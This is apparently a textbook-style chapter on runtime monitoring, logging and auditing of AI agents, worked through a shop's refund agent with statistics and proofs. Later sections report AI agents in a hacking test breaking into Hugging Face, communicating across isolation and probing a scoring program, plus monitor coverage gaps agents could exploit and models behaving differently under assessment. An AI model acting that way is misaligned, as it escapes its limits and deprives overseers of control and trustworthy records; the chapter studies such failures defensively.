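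*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, explains that a monitor usually can't measure accuracy directly because new inputs arrive without correct answers. The monitor can instead measure how far the inputs, or the network's internal representation of them, have moved from familiar data. The paper recommends testing each monitor on deliberately altered data and storing records so that engineers can later find the failures the monitor missed.

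A drift alarm can go off even when the agent is making no mistakes, such as when it is handling a wave of unwanted presents in January. Errors can also rise without any drift, for instance if the supplier updates the language model and it starts misreading the returns policy.

A fairness monitor compares outcomes between groups, as the shop's alarm on the approval gap does. Over a window of a thousand decisions, chance alone will sometimes produce a gap wider than the permitted five points. If both groups have a true approval rate of 80 per cent and each accounts for 500 of the decisions, the typical random error in the gap (its standard error) is:

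√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025

A random gap of more than five points would then appear in about one window in 20. If only 100 of the thousand requests were in Spanish, such a gap would appear in nearly one window in four. The shop could use a longer window for small groups, but it would notice real problems later.

The shop still needs the monitor even if the group is hidden from the agent. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite research in which credit-scoring systems learned biases about gender and race even though those variables weren't in the training data. When the alarm sounds, the shop could send all refusals in the affected group to staff until someone finds the cause, which might be a poor translation or a different mix of complaints.

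### A test that can run forever

Monitors check the same system repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a monitor ran an independent test every day with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

Suppose staff judge every case against the refund policy. The shop accepts a violation rate of 1 per cent and wants an alarm if the rate is 3 per cent. It keeps a score that starts at 1:

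- After a violation, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01, which is 3.
- After any other case, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98.
- Raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is how much more likely that result is at a rate of 3 per cent than at 1 per cent. If every 25th case is a violation, each block of 25 cases multiplies the score by about 1.84. The score after each block is then 1.8, 3.4, 6.2, 11.4 and 21.0, so the alarm comes at case 125.

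To see how often the alarm is false, suppose the true rate is exactly 1 per cent. The average multiplier is:

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The score is therefore like a gambler's money in a fair game: whatever has happened so far, its expected value after the next case equals its current value. Now suppose the shop stops at the alarm, or after n cases if there hasn't been one. Stopping early can't change the average result of a fair game, so the average final score is still 1. The score is never negative, and it is at least 20 in every run that ends in an alarm. This gives:

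20 × P(alarm within n cases) ≤ 1

The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5 per cent, for every n, so the chance that one ever happens is also at most 5 per cent. The general result, Ville's inequality, also covers true rates below 1 per cent, where the score shrinks on average. The cases don't have to be independent, but the chance of a violation must stay at or below 1 per cent whatever happened in earlier cases.

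If the true rate is 3 per cent, we can estimate the time to an alarm by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The logarithm of the score rises on average by this much per case:

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

The logarithm of the score has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.00. At an average gain of 0.0132 per case, that takes roughly 230 cases. The true average is somewhat higher because the last violation usually carries the score past 20. Individual runs vary a lot. Three violations in a row at the start would take the score to 27 and raise the alarm after three cases, while an unlucky run could take many hundreds.

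The test takes much longer to raise an alarm when the rate is between those two. At 2 per cent it needs about 1,500 cases. Below about 1.8 per cent the score tends to shrink, so the test may never raise an alarm.

A long good record also slows the test. After 1,000 cases at a rate of 1 per cent, a typical score is about 0.0001. If the rate then rose to 3 per cent, the alarm would take around 930 cases instead of 230. The shop could reset the score to 1 every month, but each reset would bring a new chance, of up to 5 per cent, of a false alarm.

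### Where runtime checks break

The pseudocode rule near the start of this section compares each refund with the price of the order but ignores earlier refunds on the same order. A customer who paid 80 dollars could ask for 80 dollars back in five separate chats, and the gate would approve all five requests. The rule should subtract previous refunds from the price. The gate has to read those refunds from the shop's records because they don't appear in the current conversation.

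Even the right record may be out of date. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' records while the system runs. In a shop, that assumption fails whenever two agents, or an agent and a member of staff, work on the same order at once.

**Late warnings.** Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in their driving tests. In one scenario, the strictest threshold gave 15 seconds of warning, but the two looser thresholds gave only 0.01 seconds, too little for any driver or planner to use. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, the same as one control cycle of the driving software. The team learned each Markov chain from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than they would need for a statistical guarantee of its accuracy.

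Delays in learning the truth can matter more than computing time. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The shop's sequential test also lags. If the shop handles 100 requests a day and staff take a week to judge each one, the score is always 700 cases behind.

**Actions outside the monitored channel.** A gate on payments doesn't stop the agent from issuing store credit through another tool, or from emailing a customer a promise of 500 dollars. Inputs have the same problem. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe attacks on models that accept both images and text, in which an image helps a harmful prompt get past the guardrail. A monitor that reads only the text would miss the attack. They advise listing every path data takes into, through and out of the system, then monitoring those where a failure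 is plausible, since monitoring every path for everything would take too many resources.

Some engineers would rather take tools away from an agent than monitor how it uses them. This is better where possible, because an agent that can't issue store credit doesn't need to be monitored for it. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that such constraints require someone to predict the failure, while monitoring is for failures nobody predicted. But fixed monitoring rules also require predictions, so their reply mainly supports broader checks, such as drift detection and review by another model.

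**Alerts that nobody reviews.** In the earlier example, the second model flagged 297 of 10,000 proposals, and 198 of the flags were mistakes. At five minutes each, reviewing all 297 would take nearly 25 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. They suggest monitoring high-stakes uses of agents more heavily than low-stakes ones. The shop could apply fixed rules to every payment and send staff only the larger refunds that its second model flags.

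The shop also has to choose what happens to a held refund if no one reviews it. If the gate keeps holding the money, an honest customer has to wait. If the gate pays automatically after an hour, the alert can't stop the refund after that and is useful only to someone who reads the log later.

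## Checks made after the fact

Suppose a customer complains in November that the agent refused her a refund in April. It is too late to stop that decision, but because the run is over, an investigator can settle questions that a live monitor had to leave open, provided the shop recorded enough at the time.

### What the record must contain

To judge the April refusal, the investigator needs five kinds of information.

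| What to record | In the shop's log | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | The customer's messages and photos, and the order record as the agent saw it | Whether the agent misread the facts or had the wrong ones |
| **Model version** | The exact version, the service that hosted it, its instructions and its settings | Which system made the decision |
| **Rules in force** | The version of the refund policy and limits on that day | Whether the decision broke a rule that the shop has since changed |
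| **Actions** | The model's proposal, the gate's verdict and any payment | Whether the model refused the request or the gate blocked the refund |
| **Authority** | The agent's permissions, or the name of the person who approved the step | Whether anyone was entitled to take the decision |

The shop has to plan this record before launch and capture it while the agent runs, even though the check comes much later. An order record changes once the parcel is returned, and a supplier may update a model without changing its name. If the log lists only "the current model", nobody can work out in November which model that was in April. The shop also has to plan for the quarterly audit, because an auditor can't compare language groups if the log doesn't include language.

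The record also needs protection against later changes. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

h₄₀ = H(h₃₉, entry 40)

If someone alters entry 40, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The shop could rebuild the whole chain to hide the change, so it should send the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, every evening. A rebuilt chain would then not match the auditor's copy.

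A hash chain doesn't reveal entries that were false when written or payments the shop never logged. To find unlogged payments, the auditor can compare the log with the bank statement. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's outputs as untrusted and the systems that record them as security-critical. The shop's payment module should therefore write the entry for each payment, and the agent should have no permission to edit the log.

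### Replaying one decision

Replay, which means running a recorded case again, works well for the shop's conventional software. Given the logged proposal, the order record as it was in April and the April rules, the gate should return the verdict in the log. If it doesn't, the log or the software is faulty.

The language model is harder to replay because its output may be partly random. If the investigator runs the April request 20 times and the model refuses 14 times, the estimated refusal rate for that request is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 85. This doesn't show that the original refusal was right.

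If a customer who wrote in Spanish says that the agent would have approved her request in English, the investigator can translate the request and run both versions repeatedly. Suppose the model refuses the request in 14 of 20 runs in Spanish and 10 of 20 in English. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 30 points either way. With 400 runs of each version, the margin would fall to about 7 points.

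Even at the lowest randomness setting, a model accessed over the internet may not give the same output twice. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, analyse an experiment in which four models from two families each decided 50 approve-or-decline cases three times at this setting. In each family, the decision changed between runs in 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case. The wording of the reasons changed much more often, in 40 combinations in one family and 24 in the other, though different words can express the same reason. A different explanation on replay is therefore not enough to conclude that someone altered the log.

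The supplier may also have withdrawn the model. Among 22 retirements at three suppliers, the median time from a model's release to its retirement was 16.4 months. Some models are withdrawn from one service earlier than from another. For example, Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own service in February 2026, before Google Cloud's shutdown date. A legal duty to keep logs doesn't oblige a supplier to keep the model available.

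Rerunning a case on a retired model's recommended replacement does not reliably show what the retired model decided. When Ku and Siddiqui compared one retired model with the successor its host had recommended, the usual decision differed in 19 of the 50 cases. In 18 of those, the old model approved and the new one declined. They made this comparison after the experiment, using runs with different settings. The old model could write at most 120 tokens (word fragments) and the new one 900, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if the new model declined a case, that would be poor evidence that the old one had declined it.

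If the shop knows the model's retirement date, it can replay its open disputes before then. It could also choose a model it can run on its own computers and keep a copy. Otherwise, the log still records what the agent did in April, but nobody can test what it would have done if the request had been different.

### Proving that a decision followed a secret rule

Sometimes the investigator isn't allowed to see the rule. The shop may keep its fraud rules secret because customers could exploit them. A refused customer then can't tell whether the shop applied its normal rule or invented one for her.

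Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a cryptographic solution. It relies on commitments, which are published values that fix a secret without revealing it, and on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Before making any decisions, the shop publishes a commitment to its rule.
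2. With each decision, it publishes a commitment to the facts it used and a proof that the committed rule, applied to those facts, gives this result.
3. The customer checks the proof and can ask to see the facts about herself.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the shop to reveal the rule, and the commitment exposes any attempt to substitute a different one.

An invented example shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose the shop multiplies the number of a customer's earlier claims by a secret weight and sends high scores to staff. It has to prove that it correctly scored a customer with three earlier claims. Every number below is the remainder after division by 23.

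- Before launch, the shop chooses the weight 2 and a random number, 5. It publishes 2² × 3⁵, which leaves 6. This is the commitment to the weight.
- The customer's score is 3 × 2 = 6. The shop commits to it with a new random number, 1, and publishes 2⁶ × 3¹, which leaves 8.
- The auditor cubes the first commitment, and 6³ leaves 9. Cubing multiplies the hidden weight by three, so 9 is a commitment to the correct score, although the auditor doesn't know what that score is.
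- If the shop's score is correct, 8 and 9 hide the same number and differ only by a power of 3. Since 8 × 4 leaves 9, the shop must show that it knows a number d for which 3ᵈ leaves 4. Here d is 3.
- The shop picks another random number, 8, and publishes 3⁸, which leaves 6. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 5.
- The shop answers with 8 + 5d, which is 23. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so it can send 1 instead.
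- The auditor checks that 3¹ equals 6 × 4⁵. Both leave 3, so the proof passes.

If the score were wrong, the shop could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The auditor learns nothing about the weight, because anyone could produce an equally convincing set of numbers without knowing it, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating the number that the shop publishes before the challenge. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to guess the challenge or find the exponents by trial. General-purpose proof systems can do something similar for a whole program.

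The proof doesn't show that the weight is fair, or that the customer made three earlier claims. A proof would also take much more computation for the language model than for a short scoring rule, because the model does billions of calculations for each word. If the shop doesn't need secrecy, it can publish the rule and let anyone redo the sum.

### An audit of the approval gap

Suppose the quarterly audit finds that the agent approved 900 of 1,000 requests in English and 860 of 1,000 in Spanish. The gap is 4 percentage points. Its standard error is:

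√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

The 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, or about 1.2 to 6.8 points.

Whether the shop has met its five-point limit depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the quarter's decisions, and these 2,000 were all of them, the gap was exactly 4 points and the shop complied, so no interval is needed. If the limit applies to the agent's underlying tendency, or if the 2,000 are a sample from a longer log, the audit is inconclusive because the interval includes values above 5. To show that a 4-point gap is really below 5, the auditor would need about 8,100 decisions in each group.

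Every refusal could be defensible on its own. Suppose each group includes 100 borderline requests that a reasonable employee could either approve or refuse. The agent approves 70 of the borderline requests in English and 30 of those in Spanish, along with 830 of the other 900 requests in each group. The totals are then 900 and 860, and a reviewer would not have to call any of the decisions wrong.

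The same totals could also arise if the agent treated both groups alike. Suppose it approves 95 per cent of requests about damage and 70 per cent of all others, whatever the language:

| | Damage: approved / requests | Other: approved / requests | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 760 / 800 | 140 / 200 | 900 |
| **Spanish** | 608 / 640 | 252 / 360 | 860 |

The whole gap then comes from the mix of complaints. The auditor can tell the two explanations apart only if the log includes the type of each complaint. If the agent assigned that type itself, it might have filed some Spanish complaints about damage under "other", and the problem would not show up in the table. Someone who reads Spanish should reclassify a sample of the original messages.

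A live fairness monitor uses the same arithmetic, but the auditor has a full quarter of decisions and time to investigate the cause.

### The Hugging Face investigations

The auditor examining the approval gap knows in advance which fields the log needs, but investigators of an unexpected incident have to work with whatever records exist.

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published separate reports on the break-in in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

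METR was less definite about the agents' motive, but they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators can use an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its aims, but this is the agent's own account and may be incomplete or misleading.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Although OpenAI had the records, it concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

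The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's, and complained that OpenAI had reflected little on its decision-making and safety culture. Investigators need internal documents and interviews with staff to learn why managers thought the test was safe to run, because the logs cover only the agents' actions. Investigators also can't tell from the logs of one incident how often similar agents would do the same thing.

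### Whether the record understates the problem

METR proposed on 14 October 2026 that AI developers give outside assessors private interviews with staff, let them publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the proposal. Interviews could reveal incidents that staff remember but no log contains.

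Someone assessing a developer's models from its records needs to know what misbehaviour the records contain and how much would go unrecorded. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make, including that a model never tried to subvert its developers' controls during internal use and that the developers would detect subversive reasoning. Without the second claim, a clean record is weak support for the first.

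The record can have gaps because monitoring doesn't cover everything. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. If a monitor with that coverage caught all 12 incidents in the traffic it read, and incidents were equally common in the rest, the true total would be between 13 and 16. But an agent that wants to avoid detection may misbehave mainly in unmonitored traffic. METR also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this claim.

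Monitors also miss incidents in the traffic they do read. One way to estimate how many is to run two monitors independently on the same records. Suppose the first finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The first monitor caught two thirds of the incidents that the second found. If it caught two thirds of all incidents, there were about 60. Together the monitors found 50 different incidents, so both missed about 10. This method assumes that incidents missed by one monitor are no harder than average for the other. Both monitors would probably miss a well-hidden incident, so 60 is likely to be too low.

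Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that developers and outside evaluators have good evidence for how reliable their assessments are. It cites Anthropic's conclusion, held with only moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. Redwood argues that neither tests of what models can do nor auditing games strongly support such claims. In an auditing game, researchers build a hidden flaw into a model and see whether investigators can find it. Success with planted flaws may not carry over to a model that hides its behaviour in ways nobody planned.

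Outside assessors also need access to the underlying records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent but can't check whether it omits incidents.

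Reuters reports that, under a newer arrangement, six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. The assessors don't have access to customer data, so they might miss misbehaviour that appears only in customers' conversations.

Records of real use can also show how well tests made before deployment predicted a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The usual worry is that models that recognise a test will behave better in it than in real use. Models with better test scores still tended to behave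 better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

### Passes without evidence

A log can also contain a "pass" from a check that never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that decided whether a new version of some monitoring software could be released. On one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although one group of checks had run neither of its two cases and another had run only six of its eight.

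The cause was a database that nobody had initialised. Every case that needed it failed with an error, and the gate dropped those cases before counting violations. One of its rules was, in effect:

pass if the number of violations among the cases that ran is 0

A gate that passes when there are 0 violations also passes when no cases run. An auditor's script has the same flaw if it searches an empty file for refunds above 200 dollars and reports full compliance.

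The false passes continued for about two weeks. Jeon changed the gate to compare the number of cases that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run failed because only six of the eight cases were still running. The shop's auditor could take the expected number of payments from the bank statement and refuse to give a verdict if the log contained fewer.

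The repair couldn't show whether the checks were any good. Jeon later found that one detector in the same system had been triggering by only 0.000177 percentage points. The gate's report would have looked the same with a comfortable margin.

Other checks do run but rely on data that the system wrote itself. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) examines two automatic decisions about whether a fix had worked. The first used 24 values, all produced by the system's own programs rather than measured. The second was meant to check 45 new rows of data but read none of them, because it sorted the table by date and took the latest eight rows, which were dated about 14 months in the future. Both decisions reported success. The shop would have a similar problem if its auditor counted a dispute as settled because the agent had marked it "resolved".

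Jeon tried three remedies on a saved copy of the data:

- When the checks accepted only values from real measurements, both verdicts changed to "undetermined", because the data contained no such values.
- More detailed labels for how the system had produced each value raised the share of labelled rows from 36.1 to 98.4 per cent, but neither verdict changed.
- A single entry point that refused data of unknown origin would have rejected 3,070 of 194,620 rows. Neither decision used any of those rows.

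The second and third remedies improved the data without affecting the 32 rows behind the decisions. A high percentage of well-labelled records is therefore little help in judging a particular verdict unless someone checks the records used to reach it. The study also supports recording evidence at the time, because a program could have assigned every label as it wrote the row, whereas Jeon could reconstruct the labels only partly from the stored data. Nobody could establish where the 3,070 rows had come from.

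Both papers are small studies by one researcher, and most of the evidence comes from a single anonymous system that outsiders can't inspect. *Silent Success* covers nine cases that Jeon found partly by looking for the pattern. He didn't record how many systems he examined without finding it, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. *Empty Intersection* covers only two decisions, and Jeon was testing his own recommendations. The data contained no real measurements, so he couldn't test whether the first remedy would lead to correct verdicts when such measurements exist. Despite the small size of the study, anyone can reproduce the fault in the gate's rule by giving the rule an empty list.

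## How checks on single cases support guarantees about the whole system

An auditor who finds no refund above 200 dollars in the shop's log has learned something about the refunds in that log. If a gate checks every refund before the shop pays it, the shop may be able to claim much more, namely that no refund will ever exceed 200 dollars. The claim needs two premises:

1. Soundness: for every case c, if the checker accepts c, then φ(c) is true.
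2. Complete mediation: no action takes effect unless the checker has accepted it.

Here φ(c) means that the refund in case c is at most 200 dollars. If the shop pays a refund, the checker must have accepted it, because of complete mediation, and a sound checker accepts only refunds of at most 200 dollars. This reasoning applies to any refund, so every refund that the shop pays is at most 200 dollars. Like the proof about PocketFlow, the argument requires no assumptions about the language model.

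Both premises are claims about every possible case, so engineers have to establish them at design time and can't do it by running the gate for a year. For soundness, they can prove the checker correct or, if it has few possible inputs, try them all. For mediation, they have to examine everything around the checker. Only the payment module may hold the password for the shop's bank account, and the agent must not be able to edit the module. The module must also pay exactly what the checker accepted. If the agent can change a proposal from 80 dollars to 800 between the check and the payment, the shop will make a payment that the checker never accepted.

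The runtime work is much simpler because the gate applies the checker to one proposal at a time. If the auditor later finds a payment on the bank statement that isn't in the log, that disproves complete mediation, but a perfect match for one quarter wouldn't prove complete mediation for the next.

### A wing part designed by AI

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applies this argument to engineering work. Tan divides a project into units and records, for each one, how AI takes part and what guarantee that arrangement can give. In a "Type A" unit, AI produces something and a deterministic gate decides whether to admit it. The guarantee is that, for every valid input i and every AI output o:

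if the gate admits o for input i, then Ŝ(i, o) is true

Ŝ is an approved formal version of part of the requirement. Tan describes this as a statement about single instances, but it holds for every i and o, so it is also a universal claim about whatever the gate admits.

Tan tested the scheme on the analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Of the project's 17 units, ten depended on human judgement, six used established conventional software, and only one was Type A. In that unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's shape. The gate ran the program, reloaded the resulting shape and measured it. The shape passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Tan points out that one success is no evidence of how reliable the model is, and that the assurance comes from the gate.

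The evidence for the two premises was limited. Tan had no proof that the gate was sound. Before the study, Tan had reviewed the gate's code, and the gate had given the expected verdict in 32 test cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a good design. To keep unchecked shapes out of later stages, the program that prepared the shape for stress analysis first verified that the gate had admitted it. The stress solver ran only after a separate checker had passed all its input files. Tan ran the workflow once, with a shape that passed, so the study provides little evidence of how these controls would handle a shape that failed.

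The study also shows why Tan distinguishes Ŝ from the real requirement. The highest relevant stress in one part of the spar was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469. But the rules also required the figure to settle as the calculation became more detailed. The last refinement had changed it by 25.9 per cent, more than the 5 per cent allowed, so the software did not give a pass. The peak was at the tip of the spar, where the load enters, and the rule made no allowance for peaks there. Tan left the rule unchanged and the question to human judgement, because changing the rule after seeing the result would have defeated its purpose.

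### From single refunds to a daily total

A sound, unavoidable check on each refund doesn't keep the day's refunds within 10,000 dollars, since more than 50 refunds of 200 dollars would exceed that. So the shop's gate also keeps a running total, *T*. It accepts a refund of *a* dollars only if *T* + *a* is at most 10,000, and then adds *a* to *T*.

Let P be the amount that the shop has actually paid today. The invariant is:

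P = T and T ≤ 10,000

We can prove it by induction:

- At midnight, P and T are both 0, so the invariant is true.
- If the gate rejects a refund, neither number changes.
- If the gate accepts a refund of a dollars, T + a was at most 10,000. P and T both rise by a, so they stay equal and T stays within the limit.

The invariant is therefore true after every step, however many requests arrive. Both halves are necessary, because a counter stuck at zero would satisfy T ≤ 10,000 no matter how much the shop paid out.

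The proof about PocketFlow's agent framework was an induction of the same kind. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, recommends a similar approach to design, in which engineers build a system through a series of small changes to a model and prove that each change preserves the properties already established.

The induction has a hidden assumption, which is that the gate handles one refund at a time. Suppose T is 9,900 and two copies of the gate each receive a request for 100 dollars at the same moment:

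1. Both copies read T as 9,900.
2. Both calculate 9,900 + 100 = 10,000 and accept.
3. The shop pays both refunds, so P is 10,100.
4. Both copies write 10,000 to T.

The shop has exceeded its limit, but the counter doesn't show it, so an alarm set to go off above 10,000 would stay silent. Programmers call this a race, and ordinary tests often miss it because it happens only when two requests arrive within the same few milliseconds.

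The engineer repairs the gate by making the check and the update one indivisible step. Most databases can do this with a single instruction that adds a to T if the result is at most 10,000 and otherwise reports failure. When two such instructions arrive together, the database finishes one before it starts the other, so one refund takes T to 10,000 and the other fails.

The payment still happens outside the database, so the order of events matters. If the shop paid first and the computer crashed before updating T, the total would be too low. It is safer to update T first, which reserves the money, and then pay. The invariant becomes P ≤ T ≤ 10,000. A crash may now leave T too high, so the shop may refuse a refund it could have afforded, but it can't overspend. If the bank rejects a payment, the shop should release the reserved amount only once the bank has confirmed that no money moved.

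### Dividing a requirement into local ones

With a shared counter, the shop has to process payments one at a time. If it had warehouses in two countries, it could instead give one a daily limit of 6,000 dollars and the other 4,000. As long as each stays within its limit, the daily total can't exceed 10,000 dollars, and neither has to check what the other has paid. But one warehouse may refuse refunds while the other still has money left.

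**Privacy budgets** divide up how much a set of published figures may reveal about any one person. Suppose the shop reports that it refunded 48,300 dollars this month, and 48,220 dollars if we leave out one small village. If only one customer lives in that village, anyone can subtract the second figure from the first and learn that she received 80 dollars, which neither figure reveals alone.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each answer. An answer has privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

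P(the answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the answer from D′ is in S)

A small ε means that one person's record hardly affects the answer. If ε is 0, the record has no effect, which is a form of non-interference. For two answers with losses ε₁ and ε₂, the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to give e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the losses add up like refunds and a gate can keep a running total. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, the shop can answer ten questions. If each question asks for a number of customers, the standard method gives answers that are off by about ten on average.

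Differential privacy limits how much a system's answers could differ between databases that might have existed, so an auditor couldn't confirm it from a log of answers. A runtime gate can still enforce it by adding up the privacy loss of each answer and blocking any answer that would push the total over a set limit. This works because someone has proved the privacy loss of each type of answer in advance.

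**Assume-guarantee reasoning** divides a requirement between components that depend on one another. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system containing component M guarantees P whenever it satisfies assumption A. The simplest rule is:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩

⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

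The last line means that the two components running together guarantee P without further assumptions. In the shop, M₁ could be a payment module that never pays more than 200 dollars if every amount arrives in dollars. M₂ could be a currency converter that always outputs dollars. An engineer can verify them separately and later replace the converter without redoing the proof about the payment module.

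The assumptions generally mustn't be circular. Suppose the agent promises to pay once the warehouse confirms a return, and the warehouse promises to confirm it once the agent has paid. If neither ever acts, both keep their promises but the customer gets no refund. Circular reasoning can still be valid for safety properties if each component relies only on what the other has done up to the previous step, because the argument is then an ordinary induction.

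The Simplex architecture uses an unverified controller for normal operation and a simple, verified controller as a backup, with a monitor that decides when to switch between them. For example, an AI might drive a warehouse robot that has a top speed of 2 metres per second and can always brake to a halt within 2 metres. The monitor decides every half second, during which the robot travels at most 1 metre. It lets the AI drive only if the nearest fixed obstacle is at least 3 metres away, which leaves at least 2 metres for braking at the next decision.

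At 3.5 metres, the AI keeps control, and half a second later the robot is still at least 2.5 metres away. The monitor then brakes, and the robot stops at least half a metre short. The invariant is that the robot always has enough room to stop, and it holds however badly the AI drives.

Zheng and colleagues make Simplex the runtime layer of their proposed design for physical systems that use AI. They note that some switching thresholds, such as how uncertain an AI component may be before the backup takes over, have to come from testing and are not formal guarantees. The same difficulty arises if the robot measures distance with a camera and a neural network. If its estimates can be wrong by up to 0.4 metres, the monitor should switch at 3.4 metres instead of 3. But if the 0.4 figure comes from tests, the verified brakes protect the robot only as far as those tests can be trusted.

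### Adding up small chances of failure

Many checkers are not sound, but engineers may know roughly how often they fail. The union bound turns failure rates for single cases into a limit for a whole batch. If case i fails with probability pᵢ, then:

P(at least one of n cases fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The right-hand side is the expected number of failures. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed it, because every batch with a failure adds at least 1 to the count.

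If each of 10,000 refunds has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and each refund has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of any failure is 0.995 per cent, just under the bound. If failures cluster, the chance can be far lower. For example, if the only possible fault had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and would ruin all 10,000 refunds at once, the chance of any failure would be one in a million, the same as for each refund.

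Showing that the failure rate is as low as one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. With 3,000 such tests, the upper limit on the rate is one in a thousand. The union bound on the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 refunds is then 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, but it is still useful as a limit on the expected number of failures.

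People also combine scores in less careful ways. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, in which every dataset, model or tool carries machine-readable claims about its safety. Each claim includes a measured value, a link to the evidence and the conditions under which it applies. When developers combine the parts, the framework uses rules to calculate new claims, and an automatic gate blocks any release that breaks the developer's policy.

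In Zhao's example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate and receives 2,000 more that are 80 per cent accurate. The framework calculates a new accuracy of 92 per cent:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

That is right for a document picked at random, but not necessarily for the documents users need. If 80 per cent of questions concerned the new material, the relevant figure would be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80, or 83 per cent.

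Another of Zhao's rules could overstate safety. One model withstands attacks on 80 per cent of inputs and another on 60 per cent, and Zhao suggests the minimum, 60 per cent, as a conservative score for a system in which they vote. But if the system acts only when both agree, it fails whenever either model does. By the union bound, it could then fail on up to 20 + 40 = 60 per cent of inputs, so the guaranteed score is only 40 per cent.

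Zhao presents one illustrative case as a proof of concept. The framework could help people trace which evidence supports a release and withdraw a claim when that evidence changes. But its automatic calculations are only as good as the rules, and someone has to justify each rule for the property in question.

### TaxiNet

An error rate for single cases is also hard to interpret when a system's mistakes affect its later inputs. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line. A controller uses the estimates to steer, and the camera takes another picture after the plane moves, so one bad estimate may do no harm if the next one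 is better.

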